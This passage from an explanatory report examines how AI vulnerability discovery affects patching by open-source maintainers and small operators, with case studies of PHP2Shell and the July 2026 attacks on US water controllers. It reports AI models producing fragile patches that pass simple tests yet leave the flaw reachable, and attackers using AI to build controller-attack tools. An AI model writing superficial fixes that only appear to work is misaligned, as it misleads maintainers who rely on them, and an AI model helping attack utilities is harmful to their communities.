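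As an invented example, suppose a volunteer needs eight hours to check a report, write the fix and release it, and she values her time at $50 an hour. The fix is worth $50 to her and $10 to each of a thousand users. Its total value is $10,050 and it costs $400, but she bears the whole cost and so loses $350. If someone else did seven of the eight hours of work, she would break even.

Many volunteers do the work anyway, out of pride or a sense of duty, so the example explains why fixes are late better than it explains why they get made at all. It also suggests that another report adds to the volunteer's burden, while help with checking and patching reduces it.

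OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits offer such help in a programme called Patch the Planet, in which a Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each project. OpenAI promises in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that engineers will review findings before maintainers see them. According to the running tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, the programme has reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Its engineers have written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers have accepted 472, which is 70% of the patches and 23% of all the issues. The 23% is about twice the patched share on Anthropic's dashboard, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Patch the Planet also counts bugs that don't affect security. The remaining 1,376 issues have no patch yet, so even a programme with paid engineers finds problems faster than it fixes them.

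When maintainers have time, good reports can be enough to get flaws fixed. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws to the maintainers of aiohttp, a free networking library, who wrote and accepted all eight fixes within hours.

The success rate was higher in the pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, in which GitHub and Microsoft sent 99 checked reports to six projects. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), adds that seven Microsoft researchers spent an average of about two days per project checking the findings and working out solutions. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws, or 56%, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release, so most users couldn't yet install the other 41. All six projects were already receiving money from a GitHub security fund, so they may have been better able to respond than an average project.

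### Do AI-written patches relieve maintainers?

AI could in principle do much of the volunteer's eight hours of work. Stenberg complains in his slides that AI reports rarely contain fixes, but this is changing. Gooding (2026) explains in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that Anthropic's scanning service attaches proposed fixes to its reports. A maintainer still has to decide whether each fix is right.

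The largest test of AI-written patches is 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The researchers asked two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to patch six recently published flaws, and analysed 6,080 of the results. Only 26% fixed the flaw without causing other problems. Another 20% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 54% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. When the researchers gave the models only correct information about the flaw and the kind of fix it needed, the success rate rose to 31%. With incorrect information, it fell to 15%.

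Each attempt cost $2 to $3, so four attempts would produce about one clean patch for roughly $10, but someone would still have to work out which of the four it was. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked one route to the dangerous code and left the code itself in place. Such a patch passes a simple test but may fail against a slightly different attack.

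1Password deliberately chose flaws that needed changes in several places, and newer models have come out since. After publication, the researchers also heard that their cost limits and default settings might have reduced the models' performance. The results therefore understate how well models fix simple flaws, but they show why a maintainer can't accept an AI patch without reading it.

Google's CodeMender system contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, according to The Hacker News (2025). In July 2026 Google connected it to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that finds bugs by feeding programs large amounts of unusual input. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledge that many AI-written patches have taken maintainers more time than they saved. Google therefore tests each patch to confirm that it stops the crash and breaks nothing else,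 and for now its engineers also review each one by hand. The service covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, where a crash is clear proof of a bug. AI patches are most likely to reduce maintainers' work when, as here, an automatic test can check them and someone else's employees review them first.

### What slow patching does to operators

The earlier model of an operator that installs a share q of patches assumed that makers patch every flaw defenders find. If they patch only a share r, attackers who find the same share s of the flaws as defenders are left with

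m·s(1 − rqs)

usable flaws. For an operator that installs every patch, q is 1, and more searching by both sides can eventually reduce its exposure only if r is above one half. With 1,000 flaws and r at 12%, the operator faces 470 usable flaws when each side has found half of them and 872 when each side has found 99%. If makers patched everything, the figures would be 250 and about 10.

The 12% reflects a single point in time and includes false alarms, and r should rise as maintainers work through their backlogs. For Firefox, r is probably already close to 1. A small utility that installs every patch the day it comes out can therefore benefit from AI discovery in its web browser long before it benefits in the volunteer-maintained code inside the other products it uses.

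## Do fixes reach small organisations before attackers use them?

Few organisations install every patch on the day it comes out, and attackers can start studying a patch that same day. An operator's safety then depends on whether its installation delay is shorter than the time to exploit. The installation delay runs from the publication of the patch to the day the operator installs it. The time to exploit runs from the publication of the vulnerability or patch to the first attack that uses the vulnerability.

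### What attackers learn from a patch

An attacker can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the old version of the program with the new one, because the changed lines usually point to the mistake. If the new code rejects inputs above a certain length, for example, the old code probably mishandled long ones. The attacker writes such an input, tries it on an unpatched copy and adjusts it until it works. The maker's advisory lists the vulnerable versions, and many servers send their version number to anyone who connects, so the attacker can quickly list targets.

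Software makers have to release a patch to protect their customers, but they can delay explaining the flaw it fixes. Anthropic describes a convention of waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. The delay helps less once an AI model can work out the details from the changed code, and an operator that takes 90 days to install the patch will still be vulnerable when the details are published.

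### WannaCry and Equifax

The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a Windows flaw that its victims could have patched. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which was in Windows file sharing, on 14 March. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for it that the US National Security Agency had developed. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers released WannaCry, a worm that used the exploit to spread from computer to computer and lock files. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

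In 2017, attackers stole the records of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free program for building websites. The Struts maintainers had published a patch on 7 March, and Equifax told its staff to install it within two days. Equifax had money, but it didn't know where all its software was, so nobody patched one forgotten server, and the attackers began stealing records in May.

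An operator that took a month to install fixes would have escaped WannaCry and probably the Equifax theft, but a month is now too slow for the flaws most attractive to attackers.

### How quickly attackers and operators move

The maintainers of PHP, a free programming language used by about 70% of websites, patched a serious flaw affecting Windows servers on 6 June 2024. By 11 June, according to Cybersecurity Dive, researchers at Palo Alto Networks had confirmed attacks, and a ransomware gang was attacking any vulnerable server it could find. A researcher at Censys, a company that scans the internet, thought the victims ranged from people with personal websites to large firms.

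Nine months later, in March 2025, Censys still found 19,439 servers running versions that might be vulnerable. It checked version numbers and operating systems but did not test whether an attack would work, so the true number may be lower. This kind of scan also can't show whether a server belongs to a large organisation or a small one.

Verizon's 2025 report, which drew on vulnerability scans, found that organisations fully fixed about 54% of the tracked flaws in edge devices over the year, taking a median of 32 days. Organisations that scan for vulnerabilities are probably more careful than average, so small operators may well be slower.

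In the British government's 2025 survey, 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. In the 2024 PHP case, a business that took the full two weeks would have been open to attack for at least nine days. Murphy and Stone conclude that slow organisations will have to become faster than today's best defenders, because AI will let attackers build exploits sooner.

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch is available, as they did in 2026 with cPanel, a program for managing websites and the servers that host them. rfxn's *CVE-2026-41940 (cPanel/WHM SessionScribe)* (2026), a field journal from a publisher of server security tools, describes 17 days of quiet probing before the maker disclosed the flaw. A 72-hour surge of attacks followed after somebody published a working exploit. Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…* counted about 1.05 million servers running the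 program and found 9,595 of them, just under 1%, taking part in malicious activity.

No installation policy could have stopped the first 17 days of probing, so Anthropic also recommends protections that don't depend on any one patch, such as two-factor authentication, safer default settings and detailed logs. Fast installation would still have helped against the surge, when far more attackers had the exploit.

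### Counting flaw-days

Operators also have more patches to install. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its monthly totals to keep growing.

A flaw-day is one day on which attackers have a working exploit for one flaw that an operator hasn't fixed. Suppose that before AI discovery, operators receive 10 patches a year, attackers have an exploit for each patched flaw after 30 days, and attackers also hold three zero-days all year. After AI discovery, operators receive 40 patches a year, attackers have exploits after two days, and they hold only one zero-day because defenders have found the others. A small operator takes 90 days to install a patch both before and after, while a large one cuts its delay from 10 days to two.

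| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small operator, known flaws | 10 × (90 − 30) = 600 | 40 × (90 − 2) = 3,520 |
| Small operator, zero-days | 3 × 365 = 1,095 | 1 × 365 = 365 |
| Small operator, total | 1,695 | 3,885 |
| Large operator, total | 1,095 | 365 |

The large operator installs every patch before the exploit arrives, so its only flaw-days come from zero-days, and its exposure falls by two-thirds. The small operator's exposure more than doubles. It had about one and a half times as many flaw-days as the large operator before, and now has more than ten times as many. To get back to its original 1,695 flaw-days, it would have to cut its installation delay from 90 days to about 35.

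The increase in patches hurts the small operator more than faster exploits do, because an organisation that takes three months to install a patch was already giving attackers plenty of time. If there were still only 10 patches a year, the operator would end up with 1,245 flaw-days even with faster exploits, fewer than it started with.

The example assumes that attackers build an exploit for every patched flaw, and the result depends heavily on this. Chauvin's figures for 2025 suggest that attackers exploited about one in seventeen critical flaws. At that rate, the small operator's exposure would fall from about 1,130 flaw-days to about 570. The small operator would still fall behind the large one, but it would be safer than before. It would become less safe only if AI raised the share of flaws that attackers exploit above about 22%. Chauvin expects AI to ease attackers' shortage of time,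 which makes a large rise plausible, but nobody has measured one.

A flaw-day from a zero-day also counts the same as one from a known flaw. The cPanel attacks suggest it should count for less, since only a few attackers have a zero-day and they tend to use it quietly. If zero-day flaw-days counted a tenth as much, and attackers again exploited every patch, the small operator's exposure would rise about fivefold, from 710 to 3,557.

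### Automatic updates

With automatic updates that arrive within three days, the small operator has 40 × (3 − 2) + 365 = 405 flaw-days, close to the large operator's 365 and well below the 1,095 the large operator had before.

An automatic updater regularly checks the maker's server for a new version. If there is one, it downloads it, verifies the maker's digital signature to confirm the file is genuine, installs it and restarts the program if necessary. Nobody at the organisation has to read an advisory or find time to install the patch. The maker does the work once for everybody, so the rise from 10 patches to 40 adds almost nothing to the small operator's workload.

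The main objection is that a faulty update also reaches everybody at once. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. Makers therefore have good reason to release updates in stages, and large organisations have good reason to test them first. A small organisation has less reason to wait 90 days, because waiting achieves little after the first few days if nobody is testing the patch. In the example, waiting a week instead of three days would raise the total only from 405 to 565, and most faulty updates would be discovered in that time.

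Automatic updates work best for browsers, phones and office computers. They are harder to use on a server that runs custom software, which an update may break, and they don't help with equipment that can't be patched. Anthropic urges vendors to make updating as easy as possible and to be more persistent with customers who still run vulnerable versions.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 operators everywhere had to patch PHP again, this time because of two flaws, called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because the researchers couldn't exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, admits that it stalled for months over one of the flaws (Constantin, 2026,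 *A structural failure*). Then the security firm Calif used AI to help build working exploits.

The foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, scheduled for 21 October. A small organisation that rented its website from one of these hosts could be safe without doing anything, but one that ran its own server had to wait for the public patch.

Critical PHP vulnerabilities leaked a day before the scheduled patch, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo by shipping fixes too soon, according to Gooding (2026) in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks justified the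 early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. The dispute arose because an early fix protects one company's customers but lets attackers study the patch before anyone else can install it.

When the patches came out, many operators did not know what to do with them. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes people spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. Confirming the installation was confusing because a fully patched server running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, could still report an old PHP version number, as sonic0002's *PHP2Shell* (2026) warned. PHP 8.1 and older versions got no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*.

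Some operators took their sites offline until they could patch. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports of websites in maintenance mode, and *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks went offline. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

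On 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* still found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim of a successful attack on a European government agency. A researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoy servers, but he had deliberately made them easy to attack.

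Two days later, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported that a suspected Chinese group had taken full control of 25 firewalls on 25 October. This model of firewall, a device meant to keep intruders out of a network, contained PHP. The attackers found about 19,000 of the firewalls on the internet, learned the software version of about 5,000, and narrowed these down to 240 that suited their exploit. An automated program then worked through the list. Three of the 25 belonged to an environment linked to the US government, where the attackers also stole passwords or other credentials. The Israeli company Dream, which discovered the attack, found AI coding and hacking tools on the attackers' machines.

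The firewalls ran PHP 8.0, one of the versions without an official fix, so their owners depended on the manufacturer for a patch. Many owners probably did not know that their firewalls ran PHP. A small organisation could have updated its website on the first day and still had the flaw in its firewall.

PHP2Shell also shows how much the time to exploit depends on what counts as exploitation. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October. OffSeq, which published *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), and GreyNoise, which published *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), run similar decoys.

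| What counts as exploitation | Source | Time from patch |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt on Amazon's decoys | Arghire | 4 days before |
| First suspicious request to OffSeq's decoys | OffSeq | About 16 hours before |
| First known break-ins at real organisations | The Hacker News | 4 days after |
| First success against GreyNoise's decoys | GreyNoise | Almost 7 days after |

Even an operator that patched within an hour was too late by the first two measures, but a web server that updated itself within three days was in time by the last two. GreyNoise recorded 209,276 attempts by 28 October and confirmed only two as successful. Headlines about attacks that begin before the patch therefore make prompt installation seem less useful than it is.

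Whittaker credits the early fixes for large hosts with preventing many break-ins, but also thinks everyone got lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. That luck may not last. The head of Trail of Bits said his company had built an exploit that worked on ordinary servers but kept it private. Arghire (2026) then reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another PHP flaw had reopened the same line of attack in November. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The reaction may look excessive in hindsight for organisations that patched, but it is too early to say that for the many servers that Whittaker described as still unpatched at the end of October.

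### Choosing what to patch first

An operator that can't install every fix can use three public signals, described by Jiang and colleagues, to choose among them. CISA's catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates how severe a flaw is, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. American federal agencies had to fix flaws in CISA's catalogue by set deadlines. A 2026 directive keeps the catalogue but adds three criteria: whether the vulnerable system faces the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much damage it would do.

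The catalogue suits a small operator because it is much shorter than the list of flaws rated critical, but it includes a flaw only after attackers have used it. CISA added PHP2Shell on 26 October, five days after the patches and one day after the firewall break-ins. An operator that waited for the listing would have started patching too late, while one that prioritised by severity would have seen a score of 9.2 out of 10 from the start.

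Researchers usually test patching rules by replaying past attacks and checking which rule would have prevented the most harm. Jiang and colleagues object that attackers would have behaved differently if defenders had followed another rule. In their simulation, waiting for evidence of attacks looked better in the replay but worse once attackers adapted, and the reversal was sharper for predictions. At one cost of building exploits, patching the flaws that a forecasting model considered most likely to be exploited beat patching by severity by 2.6% of total losses in the replay, but did worse by 11.9% once attackers could respond. The attackers had moved to the flaws that defenders were leaving until last, so the forecasts were no longer accurate.

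Retraining the forecasting model on the latest attacks didn't solve the problem, because attackers adapted again and losses rose and fell from one round to the next. Multiplying the forecast by the severity score worked better and kept a 1.1% gain.

Attackers won't change their plans because of one small utility, so it can reasonably use past attacks to decide what to patch first, as long as few others follow the same rule. In simulations comparing patching by known attacks with patching by severity, the better rule changed when attackers believed that about 43% of defenders had adopted the rule being tested. Free public lists make such wide adoption more likely. But the main simulations covered only eight flaws each, so the exact percentages mean little for real patching.

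Ranking patches also takes time that a small operator could spend installing them. The operator can avoid much of this work by turning on automatic updates wherever they are available. The firewall attacks suggest that, among the remaining patches, those for internet-facing systems should come first.

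## What do the attacks on water systems show?

Faster patching would probably not have prevented the attacks that hit more than 100 American water systems in July 2026. In the cases that officials and security specialists have described, the attackers reached controllers that were open to the internet and often had a default password or none.

### A sector of very small utilities

The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which supply the same residents year-round, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). About 91% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people, and 81% serve 3,300 or fewer. The systems serving 3,300 or fewer supply only 7% of the people on community systems, while those serving 10,000 or more supply 84%.

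By these figures, a system in the smallest group has about 570 customers on average. Hiring a security specialist for $100,000 a year would cost each customer about $175 a year. The systems serving 10,000 or more have at least 55,000 customers on average, so the same specialist would cost each customer less than $2.

Most small systems therefore have no such person. Nicole Tisdale, a former White House official who now runs a policy consultancy, told a House subcommittee that the operator of a typical rural system also drives the truck, reads the meters and answers the phone, sometimes with a part-time helper (*Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale*, 2026). More than half of rural operators plan to retire within ten years. Tisdale was arguing for more federal help, but the Congressional Research Service agrees that larger systems can more easily hire specialists and replace old technology.

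Federal law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess the security of their computers and plan for emergencies, but this is voluntary for smaller systems. Larger systems can also have poor security. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected were violating the basic requirements, and its inspector general found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 of 1,062 systems serving 50,000 people or more.

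Water systems generally aren't connected to one another, so an attack on one disrupts only the community it serves, and the weakest-link model mostly doesn't apply. Tisdale objects that the harm can still spread because more than 400 military installations depend on civilian water systems. This externality is a reason for outsiders to help pay for a small utility's security, but one utility's carelessness still doesn't make another easier to break into.

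### The attacks of July 2026

A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls pumps and valves. It is a common type of operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Utilities often attach a controller to a cellular modem so operators can check a distant pump station without driving there.

Small towns had already suffered attacks on such equipment. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran broke into a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Two months later, hackers linked to Russia made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, a Texas town of fewer than 5,500 people. The United States and Iran went to war on 28 February 2026. In April, American agencies published CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) to warn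 of a new campaign. They updated the warning on 22 July, a few days before the largest wave of attacks.

Between 26 and 28 July, several Minnesota towns reported trouble at their water plants. In Braham, which has about 1,700 residents, a pump at the treatment plant stopped working. Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump by hand, while the town drew on a storage tank (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed overnight. Two New Jersey utilities lost their automated systems and switched to manual operation without disrupting service (ABC7 San Francisco, *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran*, 2026).

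On 30 July, the FBI and the EPA reported in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that the attackers had changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses. This stopped operators from monitoring their equipment and, in some cases, from controlling it. At least one organisation also found changes to the program running on its controllers. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

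The known extent of the attacks grew over the following month. The FBI had reports from at least seven states by 30 July. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) raised the number to a dozen on 4 August but reported no widespread disruption. In late August, CISA gave the first federal count, more than 100 systems, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

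Only about half of these can be placed on a map. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compiles press reports. Its state totals are 36 for Minnesota, nine for Michigan, three for Georgia, two for New Jersey and one for Alabama. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces these figures. Minnesota's total may be the highest because it suffered most or because its officials were more open about the attacks.

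If all 100 were community drinking water systems, they would be about 0.2% of the national total. The average utility therefore faced a small risk that month, but the risk was much larger for a utility with an exposed controller.

### How sure is the link to Iran?

Iran is probably responsible, but the evidence is weaker for the July attacks than for the spring ones. The April advisory attributed the spring campaign to Iranian-affiliated hackers. The FBI and the EPA did not name a country in their July notice, and McLaughlin reports that the government had still not officially blamed anyone by 12 August. An anonymous specialist told her that intelligence linked the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The United States sanctioned several Iranian hackers on 24 August, but for other break-ins (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*).

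The sources also disagree about whether anyone claimed responsibility. McLaughlin wrote that no group had, but CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* attributes a claim to CyberAv3ngers, the group linked to the Aliquippa attack. The claim may have come after her article. CSIS points out that Iranian groups tend to exaggerate their attacks for publicity, so the claim would be weak evidence in any case. CSIS's stronger evidence is that the targets match those of earlier Iranian attacks.

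If Iran was responsible, it probably wanted to frighten the public rather than make money, so Braham's small size did not protect it. Braham's mayor told McLaughlin that the target was "the internet access points and the vulnerable technology," not the town itself.

It is less clear whether small utilities were hit harder than large ones. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial equipment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the attackers were going after small utilities with exposed controllers and default passwords, but CISA (2026) warned that they were targeting "water entities of all sizes". Both could be right. Most utilities are small, so attackers who hit whatever they find online will mostly hit small ones. Without knowing the victims' sizes, nobody can tell whether a small utility was at greater risk than a large one.

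### The attackers didn't need a new flaw

None of the official notices about the July attacks points to a newly discovered vulnerability. McLaughlin describes devices that were open to the internet with no extra protection and still had their factory username and password. The FBI and the EPA report that the attackers turned on password protection, which suggests that some controllers had none. CISA responded with three main recommendations, none of which involves installing a patch: disconnect the controllers from the internet, set proper passwords, and accept connections only from known computers.

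Many utilities may not have known that their controllers were online. Operators, suppliers or contractors had installed some of the modems connecting them without recording it, and CISA warned that routine security scans could miss these modems. A modem gets its address from the phone company, so even a good security team won't find it by scanning the utility's own addresses.

The FBI and the EPA also noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups provided by outside companies. If a contractor connects fifty towns' controllers in the same unsafe way, an attacker who learns to break into one can break into them all. The towns share the contractor's mistake, but they aren't a weakest-link system because their networks aren't connected to each other. The contractor can protect all its customers by correcting its standard set-up.

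Data stolen from suppliers could also help attackers target water systems. In August, attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control systems to water utilities, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. A ransomware group claimed the attack, which appears to be unrelated to the July wave. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs fears that attackers could give stolen design documents to an AI model and have it create tools for attacking that supplier's equipment.

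AI discovery would have changed little for utilities with default passwords, because attackers could already get in. The effect on more careful utilities could be much larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker who finds a controller online gets in 90% of the time if it has a default password and 5% of the time if it has a strong one. A newly discovered flaw in the controller then gives attackers a separate 50% chance of getting in. Suppose also that a secure gateway, a guarded entry point between the internet and the controllers, stops 98% of attackers from reaching the controller.

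| Controller | Chance of a break-in before the discovery | Chance after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Online, default password | 90% | 95% |
| Online, strong password | 5% | 52.5% |
| Behind a gateway, default password | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Behind a gateway, strong password | 0.1% | about 1% |

The discovery most hurts a utility that has changed its password but left its controller online. Installing a patch would return that utility's risk to 5%. If no patch exists, the risk stays at 52.5% until the utility moves the controller behind a gateway. In this example, a controller with a default password behind a gateway is safer than an online controller with a strong password.

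### Attackers are starting to use AI on controllers

The agencies reported no use of AI in their notices of 30 July. Three weeks later, in NSA's *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), five American agencies warned that attackers, whom they did not identify, were using AI to write tools for breaking into Siemens controllers. The attackers were looking for targets in water, energy, food and other industries, and relied on weak passwords and already public vulnerabilities.

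The agencies judged that the attackers were mostly scouting and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. They also wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools. This fits Murphy and Stone's prediction that AI will relieve the shortage of skilled attackers. It also makes patching more important than it was in July, and the agencies urged owners to install critical patches as well as take the controllers offline.

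Tests also suggest that AI can help people attack this kind of equipment. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a September report in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop attacks on controllers used by water utilities and other industries. This result is more relevant to utilities than the public tests Epoch AI reviewed, which drew largely on web browsers and Linux. But helping a hacker develop an attack takes much less capability than carrying one out alone. The danger to small utilities depends on how much the hacker still has to know, because that determines how many more people could attack them with AI's help.

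AI may eventually help defend controllers as well. Vanderbilt University is working with volunteers from Project Franklin to train AI agents that would protect water equipment from attackers in real time. The volunteers help rural water utilities with security. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is paying for the work on the agents.

### Flaws that have no fix

A water utility often can't install a patch when it wants to. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, who now advises a security company, told McLaughlin that the manufacturer has to certify the fix first and that the plant may have to shut down for the installation. Some equipment is decades old, and manufacturers eventually stop supporting old products. The FBI and the EPA warn that attackers routinely target unsupported products because they no longer receive patches.

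*We need to stop confusing compliance with security* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers a study by Securin of security flaws in American water equipment. Securin found that 42% of the flaws it identified had no fix. It also found nearly twice as many flaws as federal records show, so a utility that checks only those records would miss almost half of them. Securin sells services for finding and managing vulnerabilities, so it gains when utilities worry about them.

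The 42% is a share of flaws, not of equipment or risk. A flaw in a controller that three towns use counts as much as one in a controller that three thousand use. Some flaws without a patch may also have a workaround. But even if the true figure were half as high, installing every available patch could not make the equipment secure.

The earlier formula for usable flaws shows how much this matters. If manufacturers patch 58% of the flaws that defenders find, and attackers and defenders search equally hard, the results for 1,000 flaws are:

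| Share each side finds | Utility installs every available patch | Utility installs 40% of available patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 355 | 442 |
| 99% | 422 | 763 |

If every flaw had a patch, the diligent utility would have about 10 usable flaws instead of 422. The slow utility would be sixty times as exposed as the diligent one, instead of less than twice as exposed. Because some flaws can't be fixed, the gap between strong and weak utilities depends less on patching and more on whether they can replace or shield old equipment.

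Publishing a flaw in a device that will never get a patch gives attackers information. It helps the owner only if the owner responds by replacing the device, finding a workaround or taking it offline. If a utility's only operator never reads the advisory, publishing the flaw just makes the utility easier to attack.

### Taking controllers off the internet

Disconnecting controllers from the internet protects them against weak passwords, old flaws and undiscovered flaws, even when the equipment can't be patched. A utility that needs remote access can put all its controllers behind one gateway, as CISA recommends, so that nobody on the internet can connect to a controller directly.

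In the Colonel Blotto game described earlier, a poor defender with 20 points to protect and a budget of 5 had a 12.5% chance of staying secure against an attacker with a budget of 1. If a gateway reduced the 20 points to one, the same budget would give the defender a 90% chance.

The gateway can have vulnerabilities too, as did the 25 firewalls that attackers took over through PHP2Shell. But a utility can choose a gateway that still gets patches, preferably automatic ones. It then has one device to keep up to date instead of 20 it can't patch. AI discovery can help this utility, as long as the fixes for its gateway arrive and get installed in time.

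An operator who disconnects a controller completely has to check it in person, which takes time. Checking six pump stations every day would take three hours if each visit took half an hour. A gateway avoids most of the driving, but somebody has to set it up and maintain it. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that keeping internet-connected technology secure would take too much time, money and expertise, so he had deliberately kept it out of his own wastewater system, which has never needed a gateway.

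Even basic security steps may be hard for utilities that have already connected their equipment to the internet. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky write in CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026) that about 80% of American water systems lack basic security practices. Four months after CISA told utilities to take their controllers offline, Udinmwen reported that hundreds were still exposed and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising. Outside help is only beginning to reach small utilities, for example through the Water Watch Center, which Water Online's *Hunting Viruses In Your Water System* announced in August.

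Utilities also need to cope with attacks that succeed. CSIS credits manual controls and backup water supplies with preventing severe harm in July. Both are forms of self-insurance, so they work whether attackers use a default password or a flaw newly found by an AI system.

Manual control helps only if somebody notices the attack. In July the operators noticed because they lost contact with their equipment. According to Tisdale, the Chinese group Volt Typhoon stayed inside the systems of the water facility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for at least nine months before anyone found it. Calderone told SC Media that CISA had also confirmed attacks in which intruders disabled safety shutdowns while the operators' screens still looked normal. Operators who trusted those screens would have no reason to switch to manual control.

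## Do hospitals, local governments, small power utilities and small banks show the same pattern?

Hospitals have much the same trouble with medical devices as water utilities have with pump controllers, because the owner often can't change the software on equipment that another company makes. Small banks are at the other extreme, because many rent their most important software from a supplier that patches it for all its customers at once. Local governments and small power utilities fall in between.

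In May 2026, trade associations from energy, healthcare, finance and other industries jointly asked the American government to act against AI-enabled attacks. They stressed that their sectors are deeply interconnected, according to *Leading American Trade Associations Urge Federal Action to Address AI-Enabled Cyber Risk* (2026) from ICBA, which represents small American banks. But the sectors depend on others in quite different ways.

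| Sector | Who writes the software | Who installs patches | How attackers usually get in | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Records suppliers and device manufacturers | Hospital staff on computers, often only the manufacturer on devices | Phishing, known vulnerabilities | Patients, nearby hospitals |
| Local governments and schools | Suppliers of tax, court and pupil records software | A small IT team or contractor, or the supplier for online services | Phishing, stolen passwords | Residents, pupils |
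| Small power utilities | Makers of control equipment, firewalls and billing software | The utility or its contractor | Firewalls with known flaws, stolen passwords | Everyone who needs electricity |
| Small banks | A few large suppliers | The supplier on the main banking system, the bank on its own computers | Known vulnerabilities, weak passwords, phishing | Depositors |

The column on how attackers get in is the least certain because it relies on surveys, regulators' judgements and individual incidents. The evidence about who else suffers is much better, at least for hospitals.

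### Hospitals

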